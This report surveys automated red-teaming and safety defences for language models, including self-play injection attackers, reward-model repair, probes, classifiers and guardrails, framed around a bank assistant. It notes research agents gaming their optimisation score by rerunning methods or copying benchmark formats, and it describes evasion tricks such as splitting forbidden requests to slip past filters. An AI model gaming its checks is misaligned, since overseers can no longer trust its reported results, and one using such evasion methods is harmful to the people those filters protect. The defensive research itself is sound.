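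With a single defender, early versions of the attacker often came to rely on a few tricks. Adding defenders that resist different attacks makes relying on one trick less rewarding. If there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different trick, an attacker that always uses the same trick wins a third of its contests, while one that first finds out which defender it faces can win all of them. OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many did not work on the others, so the attacker had tailored them to particular models.

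OpenAI also tested attacker checkpoints against defender checkpoints from the same run, much as Diao and colleagues had. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every defender, including early ones, so they had not forgotten old attacks while learning new ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to collapse.

OpenAI's controlled comparison on direct injections is the best evidence that self-play itself helps. A smaller GPT-5 model was trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen one, a frozen one that could test drafts, and one that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the fastest gains and the most robust defender.

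GPT-Red also finds attacks in settings it did not train on. OpenAI recreated a public injection challenge with GPT-5.1 as the target, and GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of this lead came from being able to test drafts of its attacks, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without that ability and substantially better with it. OpenAI notes that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It changed one item's price to $0.50, had the machine order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancelled another customer's order.

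### Results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI did not release GPT-Red, but used it to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. For one test, the developers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left out one dataset from each main area, and all agentic coding tasks. Most of the tests relied on GPT-Red's own attacks:

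| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the injection challenge | GPT-Red, testing drafts on the model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from the challenge | People | The model resisted all of them |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red | The model resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-Red | The model resisted 95.9% |
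| GPT-Red's direct injections as a whole | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |

The only human attacks in this table are a weak test, because people wrote them in 2025 against earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The rerun is stronger evidence because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. OpenAI notes that the rerun left out the safeguards around the model, so real attackers should succeed less often.

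The worst results are on the held-out sets. They are also the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI chose some of those attacks for their strength and label errors can keep any model from scoring 100%. GPT-5.6 scored above 97% on several older injection benchmarks, which cover developer tools and browsing.

Comparing GPT-5.6 with older models cannot isolate the effect of GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the injections that imitate its reasoning, but GPT-5.6 differs from it in many ways besides its training with GPT-Red. Earlier versions of GPT-Red also helped train the models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

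OpenAI continued the method with GPT-6. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, and that resistance to its direct injections reached 99.99%. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested the model on 1,810 attacks from its competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

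Both tests showed an improvement, but its size differed. The failure rate against GPT-Red fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If Gray Swan's attempts were independent, its figures would correspond to a fall from about 2.1% to 0.6% per attempt, a factor of 3.5. The choice of scenarios may explain some of the difference, but a model would also plausibly improve most against the attacker used to train it. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, so even the smaller gain may come partly from those safeguards rather than entirely from the weights.

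Indirect injections remain harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out this gap in GPT-5.6's results, and it persists in GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. Roughly 29 in 1,000 indirect attacks succeeded, compared with one in 10,000 direct ones. For a bank whose assistant reads customers' documents, the indirect rate matters more.

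GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on text injections, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on jailbreaks too. An attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests. OpenAI also found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Repairing the reward model first

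All of these methods depend on the program that scores the replies. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a method from Amazon, therefore attacks its scoring program, the reward model, as well as the model being trained.

Their attacker, which they call the Safety Mentor, builds each prompt from four ingredients: a harmful topic, a persona for the user, a task and a way of justifying the request. It also writes one harmful and one safe reply to the prompt. The target then answers the prompt, and a judge scores its answer from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model scores the Mentor's two replies, which shows whether the reward model can recognise harm even when the target's answer is safe. After a successful attack, the program raises the chance of choosing each of its ingredients again by up to 40%, before rescaling.

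The results fall into three types of failure:

- **Type A:** The reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, but the target does not produce such a reply.
- **Type B:** The target gives a harmful reply, and the reward model correctly gives it a low score.
- **Type C:** The target gives a harmful reply, and the reward model gives it a high score.

Type C is the most serious, because nothing in the training process will correct the reply. Liang and colleagues first fine-tune the reward model on types A and C. They then use the repaired reward model to train the target on the prompts from types B and C.

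A small example shows why engineers should repair the reward model before training the target. Suppose the target writes two replies to a type C prompt, and the faulty reward model gives the refusal 0.4 and the harmful reply 0.7. The training method compares each score with the average for the prompt, which is 0.55. The harmful reply is 0.15 above average, so training meant to repair the target makes that reply more likely. If the engineers repair the reward model first and the scores become 0.8 and 0.1, the refusal is 0.35 above the new average of 0.45, and the same training step makes the refusal more likely.

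The team repaired Qwen3 1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge rated completely safe. The middle column gives results for the same two-stage repair using 10,800 examples from a general safety dataset instead of the 4,000 that ARES generated.

| Benchmark | Before repair | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam | 28 | 67 | 96 |
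| StrongReject | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| HarmBench | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74 | 82 | 96 |

Training on attacks tailored to the model's own weaknesses thus improved safety more than training on a larger general dataset, even on PKU-SafeRLHF, which matches the general data. The whole process took about 13 hours on eight GPUs, including nine hours to find attacks.

Liang and colleagues support the order of repair mainly with argument. The experiment that comes closest to testing it trained only the target, without repairing the reward model, and reached a safety rate of 86% on HarmBench, compared with 95% when both were repaired. That version also used 3,000 attacks instead of 4,000, so the missing repair may not explain the whole gap.

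When the team attacked the repaired system again, the share of attacks that exposed a failure had dropped from 63.5% to 4.3%. This figure probably overstates the improvement, for the reason SEAS showed. The second test did not include an attacker trained to beat the repaired model, because the Safety Mentor changes which ingredients it combines but its weights stay fixed. ARES also covers only single text messages, and Liang and colleagues did not design it to stop the random-looking strings that gradient search produces.

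A bank that repairs its assistant only by supervised fine-tuning has no reward model to fix. But the same problem can arise if a judge chooses the training answers, as in MART, so the engineers should check the judge on the discovered attacks before using its choices.

### Agents that design the repair

MART, GPT-Red and ARES follow training recipes that people wrote. More recent systems leave much of the recipe to an AI agent, which decides what data to create, trains the model, looks at the results and tries again.

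*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes such a system, built in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The system starts from a single example of bad behaviour. One agent proposes a possible cause of the failure and related kinds of request that might also trigger it, then creates 20 harmful and 20 harmless queries for each kind. After ten rounds, it has 50 to 60 kinds. The system sets aside about a tenth of these, often the most complicated or unusual, to test whether the repair generalises.

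A second agent then fine-tunes an adapter, choosing the learning rate, the number of epochs and the mix of harmful, harmless and general examples. It tries up to 30 combinations, aiming for a failure rate below 5%, a capability loss of at most one point and as few false refusals as possible. The researchers tried A3 on three problems in Qwen 2.5 7B: excessive agreement with users, political bias, and jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks.

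On held-out kinds of request, the repaired model gave in to mistaken users 5.3% of the time, just above the 5% target, and wrongly resisted correct users 1.1% of the time. Its failure rate on an outside benchmark of the same behaviour fell from 68% to 42%, so A3 left much of the problem unsolved outside its own tests. For the combined jailbreaks, the researchers compared A3 with a simpler approach that generated ten times as many prompts as it needed and trained on the most harmful tenth. The simpler approach left a failure rate of 12.7% on held-out kinds of jailbreak, well above the 5% target.

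In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents invent the training method as well as the data. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on one of ten problems, which included jailbreaks and prompt injection. They shared results on a forum, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not use a stronger model to write the training answers.

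The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model resisted 60% of attacks before the repair and 90% after, the repair closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only one kind of attack.

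The top method for every problem also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For jailbreaks, the hidden test used an unfamiliar family of attacks, and for prompt injection it replaced text tasks with tasks for tool-using agents. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The best methods did better than ideas from 28 human researchers. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

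Agents that optimise a score may look for ways to raise it without solving the problem. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten it copied the format of a benchmark into the training data. None of the flagged methods became the reported method.

In a test closer to a real laboratory's work, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the score on a different audit would probably be lower.

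Skye and Eam's experiment in November 2026 shows how far a general coding agent can get without a special pipeline. Their starting point was the version of Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed. The agent's score combined five measures, including harmful help, needless refusals and whether the model gave a valid reason for declining. On the held-out questions, the grader gave these results:

| Model | Judgments of harmful help, of 663 | Judgments of needless refusal, of 348 |
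|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 470 | 0 |
| Repaired by the agent | 1 | 25 |
| Google's official release | 26 | 8 |

The repaired model was safer than the official release on this test but refused more harmless requests. Needless refusals rose by 7.2 percentage points, which exceeded the experimenters' limit of five. The same model had stayed within that limit on the questions that the agent used during development.

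The grader judged each question three times, so the 663 judgments cover 221 questions and the 348 cover 116. Both sets came from the same two benchmarks. The result shows that the agent restored ordinary refusals, but it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

### Overfitting, over-refusal and lost capability

A model trained against attacks may learn to recognise them without learning what makes them harmful. Ge and colleagues may have seen this with strings found by gradient search. In the first round, these strings drew more harmful replies than any other attack they tried, but their success rate fell sharply after one round of safety training. Training on them gave only a mediocre improvement on naturally worded prompts, perhaps because the model could learn to spot the odd text at the end of the prompt.

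OpenAI acknowledges that models quickly overfit to small sets of attacks, so it uses a learning attacker to generate more varied ones. Chen and colleagues use several benchmarks and a hidden test. Both approaches make overfitting easier to detect, but neither covers an attack that its designers did not think to include. The bank's engineers can copy part of the method by keeping one whole class of attack, such as instructions hidden in invoices, out of the training data and testing the model on it afterwards.

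Over-refusal is the second drawback. In ARES, the share of harmless test requests that the model refused rose from 7% to 10%. Liang and colleagues limited this increase by also training the model on harmless requests that look dangerous. Without those examples, the safety rate on StrongReject rose from 97% to 99%, but wrongful refusals rose to 19%. Liang and colleagues argue that an automated repair should remove the clear failures and leave some of the ambiguous ones, because removing them all would make the model too cautious.

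The choice of attacks also affects over-refusal. Liang and colleagues trained the same target model in the same way on attacks from different generators. The wrongful refusal rate was 9% with attacks from ARES, 13% with FERRET and 19% with APRT. The model trained on ARES's attacks was also the safest, so greater safety does not always require more refusal.

OpenAI responds to this concern by saying that a model that does less is easier to protect but not usefully robust. It tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and found no general tendency to refuse legitimate requests, although its announcement gives no figures. It reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely and makes fewer needless refusals. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high-risk, so some of the extra caution applies only to a small group.

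Repair can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. MART's helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the team's own test, though it barely changed on an outside one. Ge and colleagues considered the drop acceptable because they had used no extra helpfulness data. Diao and colleagues mixed 7,000 to 14,000 general examples into each round, several times the number of safety examples, and the model's general scores held up. Google reported that adversarial fine-tuning had no significant effect on Gemini's ordinary performance, and OpenAI says the same of GPT-5.6.

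Training settings that work for one model can badly degrade another. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the settings that had worked for Qwen, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by using general examples for 85% of the training data, but then reduced the failure rate by only a little over two percentage points. The researchers recommend mixing safety examples into the model's main training data instead of adding them in a separate stage later. For the bank, that would mean retraining the adapter on past conversations and repaired attacks together. A small separate stage may still be safe, since Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 50 examples or fewer and saw little change in MMLU scores.

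A developer can miss this damage if the capability test is too small. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered one of three capability scores, yet the ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten of their reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The methods passed because the test had only 200 prompts, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a drop half that size would take about 800 prompts.

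## Training a separate classifier from the attacks

The bank's engineers can use the successful attacks to train a separate classifier that blocks similar ones, instead of changing the assistant's weights. The classifier reads a request, a reply or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. A red team usually finds far fewer attacks than a classifier needs for training, so most of the work goes into turning a few attacks into a large and accurately labelled dataset.

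### From a few attacks to a trained filter

Suppose the red team has 14 confirmed attacks on the assistant. The engineers could build a filter from them in seven steps:

1. They remove near-copies, which leaves nine attacks. A copy left in both the training and test data would make the filter look better than it is.
2. They group the nine by cause. Four might pose as bank staff, three might hide instructions in an uploaded document, and two might spread a request for another customer's details over several messages. The engineers set aside some attacks from each group for testing.
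3. They label the text. A conversation may contain a harmful request followed by a harmless refusal, so one label for the whole conversation can mislead the classifier. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had a language model split each conversation into chunks and answer a fixed set of policy questions about each one. When the answers left room for both verdicts, the chunk stayed unlabelled.
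4. They have a language model write variants that use the same trick for other harmful goals. Some variants fail. In one published example, a rewritten attack that should have asked for bomb-making instructions asked how to build a warning signal. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, recommend trying generated attacks on a model without safety training and checking that they draw harmful replies.
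5. They add harmless requests, including many that resemble the attacks.
6. They fine-tune a small language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.
7. They set the threshold using a separate set of ordinary requests.

The harmless look-alikes in the fifth step largely determine how well the seventh step can work. Suppose the bank will accept a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and honest questions about fraud make up 2% of its traffic. A filter trained only on attacks and small talk may treat any mention of fraud as harmful and give most of these questions a score of 0.9. To stay within the 0.5% limit, the engineers then have to set the threshold above 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.8 gets through. If look-alikes in the training data lower the honest questions' scores to 0.3, the engineers can set the threshold at 0.4 and catch the same attack.

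Sharma and colleagues measured this effect in a classifier for chemical-weapons content. Adding harmless examples written for the purpose improved its robustness by more than 40%, although the versions with and without them both trained on a general pool of harmless text as well. The added examples covered harmless chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, and everyday tasks. Requests for help with a phishing scam, for instance, counted as harmless because the classifier only had to detect chemical-weapons content, and other safeguards could deal with phishing. Leaving out any of the three groups made the classifier worse.

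Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones also need clear labels. Sharma and colleagues found that some supposedly harmless examples from automated red-teaming came so close to the forbidden categories that they added noise to the training data.

### Rapid response

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how few attacks this process needs. They chose six jailbreak strategies, such as encoding the request or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject, and gave the defence as little as one successful attack from each. Llama 3.1 70B then tried 1,000 times per strategy to write a variant, each time summarising the trick in the example before applying it to a different harmful goal. The researchers mixed the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks with an equal number of harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They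 fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the mixture for one epoch and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

Averaged over three protected models, the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered strategies, such as a different cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The altered attacks were still variants of attacks the classifier was trained on, so the experiment does not show how it would handle an entirely new strategy.

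The team compared fine-tuning with four other ways of using the same examples. A set of text-matching patterns written by a language model came closest to fine-tuning on familiar attacks. Both the patterns and the fine-tuned classifier cut the success rate more than 15-fold after one example per strategy, but the patterns lost much more of their effect on altered attacks. The other three methods compared numerical representations of prompts, showed similar past attacks to an untuned guard, or added a protective instruction to the user's prompt.

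Far fewer attacks succeeded when the classifier trained on more variants. When it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks in the combined tests succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

The fine-tuned classifier barely increased refusals of harmless requests, but the test probably understates how often it would refuse harmless requests from other sources, because Peng and colleagues drew both the harmless training data and the test requests from WildChat. Their approach also assumes that someone notices a successful attack soon enough to matter. They consider the approach a poor fit for cases where a single harmful reply could cause serious damage.

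Anthropic has made rapid response part of its protections for models that might help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company looks for new jailbreaks. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting one, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and checks past conversations with classifiers that are too slow for live use. Adjusting the live classifiers can often take one to ten days. An attack that exposes a basic weakness may require a new defence, which can take weeks or months.

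To test the process, Anthropic split about 16,000 old red-team prompts into earlier and later halves. It generated variants of the earlier attacks, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting the data by date imitates real use better than a random split, but the same people may have written attacks in both halves, which would make the later ones easier to recognise.

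Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, though deployment could add days. The update also blocked more legitimate science, raising the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that adding more harmless biology to the training data would lower the rate.

### Training data from a written constitution

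Rapid response begins with an attack that someone has already found, whereas Sharma and colleagues begin with a written constitution that lists the kinds of content a classifier should block or allow. Their chemical-weapons constitution, for example, forbids help with producing certain chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers then expand the data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks.

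Because the training data come from the constitution, the developers can rebuild the filter by editing the constitution and running the process again. If the bank's filter blocked customers who asked how to report a stolen card, the engineers could add that subject to the permitted list and generate examples of it. Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives this way in early experiments.

They fine-tuned one classifier to classify requests and another to classify replies. Both worked best when they started from a model that had only been pre-trained. A model with safety training had already learned a definition of harm, which probably conflicted with the narrower one in the constitution.

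In an automated test with 10,000 prompts about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The classifiers increased refusals only slightly on average, but the effect on chemistry was larger. They blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam and 26% of those from a graduate-level exam. Of real users' chemistry questions, they blocked 3.4% beyond those the model itself refused. A bank should likewise measure its classifier's false-positive rate separately on honest questions about fraud and money laundering.

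The 4.4% result is weaker evidence for training on red-team attacks than it may appear, because the classifiers in the 10,000-prompt test were trained without attacks from automated red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues had found that such attacks helped when training an earlier prototype, but left them out because of the noisy harmless examples. The result supports the constitution and the use of known jailbreak styles. Peng and colleagues' results are better evidence that attacks found in use can train a good filter.

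### One classifier for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor system that replaced the separate input and output filters after attackers learned to exploit their separation. Some attackers split a forbidden request into pieces, scattered them through harmless text so that the input filter detected nothing suspicious, and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that its reply made sense only alongside the request, which the output filter did not receive.

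An exchange classifier processes the request and then the reply as the model writes it, so it can connect a strange instruction with the strange answer that follows. Anthropic reused its input classifier as the exchange classifier without special training. This increased compute use by half, because the larger of the two old classifiers now had to process the replies as well.

Anthropic reduced the added computation with a cascade, in which a lightweight first stage checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not block the user, so the first stage can be much less accurate than a filter that works alone. The first stage was originally a small language model, which passed on about 10% of traffic. In the final system, it is an activation probe.

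The table compares the four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cost is relative to the separate filters.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Live traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
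| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

Anthropic's reported 40-fold cost reduction compares the final system with the single exchange classifier (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43). The final system is about 29 times cheaper than the separate filters. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

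The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the real service. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The drop is smaller, about a third, when compared with the 0.073% in the table for Anthropic's newer version of the separate filters. Two of the intermediate designs refused even less than the final one.

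The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate filters, and discoveries were independent, red-teamers would still find this few of the 15 vulnerabilities in it about a quarter of the time. The reason to expect it to do better is that it can detect links between request and reply that separate filters cannot.

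### Activation probes as a cheap first stage

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activations at one token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability of harm. The model has already computed x, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

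One difficulty in training a probe is that each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe scores every token. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless greeting, which the probe should not learn to flag. Anthropic therefore averages scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weights each position's training loss in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score before conversion to a probability. A position with a score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2 (e⁵ ≈ 148). As a result, the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has little influence on training, and confident false alarms in harmless exchanges are heavily penalised.

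On about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier, although it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than combining two language models, because the probe's and classifier's errors overlapped less. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of both scores. About 50 in every 100,000 exchanges would end in a refusal.

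Other developers have found similar savings. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on synthetic data performed about as well as medium-sized language models at detecting conversations where a mistake could cause significant harm. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

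Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. A probe that averages its scores can miss a short harmful passage in a long document. If 50 tokens score 4 and the other 9,950 score −1, the average is about −0.98, so the document looks safe. Their new designs instead use the highest score from either single tokens or short stretches of text. These designs handled long prompts better, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. That result casts some doubt on Anthropic's view that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its replies.

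Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI made the most direct use of automated red-teaming to train a probe. Their attacker targets agents, and it can change what a tool returns or go back to an earlier point and try something else. The team combined the attacker's records with data from outside suppliers to get more than a million labelled chunks, including messages and tool calls. They then trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters for the company's Beam model. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so earlier messages can affect the score of a later one.

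The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless records. The language model Kimi K3, reading the same conversations as text, detected 72.7%. When the team replayed attacks that an outside company had developed against Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Because the attacks were replayed, the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new probe. The calculation also counted an attack as blocked even if the probe flagged it only at the end of the reply, by which time some harmful text might already have reached the user.

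### Checking a reply as the model writes it

Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter that waits for the full reply either delays the user or acts after the harmful part has appeared. A streaming filter checks the unfinished reply and can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues' output classifier gives a new score after every token. For part of its training, they used the highest score so far instead of the latest one, because a system that has stopped a reply cannot undo that. To see whether the classifier acted soon enough, they cut each blocked reply at the point where the score crossed the threshold. In 1.17% of 10,000 attacks, the text before the cut was already harmful. The software around the classifier also needs testing, since a bug in the prototype let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

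*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences, because single tokens often carry too little meaning to judge reliably. It holds each new sentence in a buffer, where the guard reads it together with the request and the earlier sentences while the protected model writes the next one. The user sees a sentence only after the guard has approved it.

A guard trained only on complete replies does poorly at this task, so Yu and colleagues built a dataset of 62,000 full and partial conversations. For unsafe replies, they took extra samples from around the first sentence that revealed the harm. On one benchmark, adding partial replies to the training data raised the share of unsafe replies caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

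Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. A token-level guard from the Qwen3Guard family averaged 69.6% and 9.3% in the same tests. SentGuard's false-positive rate ranged from about 4.5% to 15.2%, and even 4.5% would be too high for a bank that wanted to block replies automatically.

False positives are a problem for streaming filters partly because these filters check each reply repeatedly. If a filter checked every sentence, wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe ones, and made independent errors, a safe reply with 16 sentences would have a 7.7% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.995¹⁶). The bank should therefore set its threshold using whole replies, since a rate that looks low for one sentence may be too high for a conversation.

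The delay is small because the guard checks one chunk while the model writes the next. Yu and colleagues simulated replies of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds for each check. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the delay was only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because the model took at least 62.5 milliseconds to write the next chunk. At 320 tokens per second, the checks fell behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

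### What a classifier adds and what it misses

The bank can replace a classifier without retraining the assistant, so an update cannot damage the assistant's other abilities, as model repair sometimes does. The engineers can also change the classifier's threshold in minutes or use different settings for different users. Anthropic, for example, checks the identity of some customers with a legitimate need and then lets them use its models without the weapons classifiers. A text classifier can protect several models at once, whereas a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

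A classifier can also catch attacks that get past trained refusals. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme against several versions of Claude. About 16% of the attacks succeeded with no safety training and 14% with it. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The first two rates are low partly because red-teamers had changed the meaning of many questions to get around the classifiers. In early experiments, the team also tried fine-tuning the model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to settings such as code.

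A classifier works poorly when the harm depends on something outside the text it reads. For example, telling a customer that the bank has approved a loan is a serious error if the bank hasn't, but the text is the same either way. An attacker can also divide a harmful project into ordinary questions and ask them in separate conversations, none of which contains anything the classifier should flag.

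Actions raise the same difficulty. Alfano and colleagues show that a classifier can learn to recognise harmful tool calls when its training data include them. But a transfer of $500 to a new account may look the same whether the customer requested it or a hidden instruction in an invoice caused it. If the assistant has accepted the hidden instruction as genuine, its written reasoning may look normal too. The bank needs a permission check to stop that transfer.

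## Writing rules and policies from the attacks

Engineers can also write a guardrail without training anything, such as a text pattern to match, a policy for a model to apply, or a limit on what the assistant's tools can do. A written rule can take effect soon after the red team reports a failure, and a compliance officer can read it. But a rule based on a few failed tests may block only the wording of those tests and leave the cause of the failures in place.

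### What each kind of rule checks

| Guardrail | What it checks | When | What happens on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Words or formats, such as a card number | Before the model reads a message or the user sees a reply | The filter blocks the text or masks part of it |
| Written policy | The meaning of a message, reply or action | At the same points, or before a tool call | The system blocks, warns or logs |
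| Dialogue rule | What the user is trying to do | After the input checks and before the reply | The system takes a scripted step or sends a fixed reply |
| Permission check | The user's identity, the tool and the values sent to it | Before the tool runs | The tool call fails |
| System prompt change | Nothing, since it only adds an instruction | Whenever the model reads the prompt | The model may or may not follow the instruction |

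NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, supports most of these. It calls each check a rail. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) defines a rail as any function that returns a yes-or-no decision about a text. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes rails for user input, dialogue, retrieved documents, tool calls and output. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*.

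Pattern filters take little compute but easily become too broad. One sample configuration in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* blocks any message that contains a person's name or the word "password". In Red Hat's demonstration, it rejects "My name is John Smith". A bank that copied these settings would block messages from customers who introduced themselves or asked to reset a password. Patterns also can't detect intent. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that retrieves a stored secret, which an engineer may run to debug a system or a thief may run to steal the secret.

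For a dialogue rule, NeMo Guardrails compares the user's message with stored examples and uses a model to identify the user's intent, such as "ask about a loan decision". The system then follows the developers' script for that intent or, if there is none, uses the model to choose the next step. It sends a prewritten reply if there is one, and otherwise the model writes the reply. The bank could use a prewritten reply to refer every question about loan approval to an adviser. This would prevent most false promises of a loan, but the rule fails if the model misidentifies the intent.

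### Guard models that read a policy

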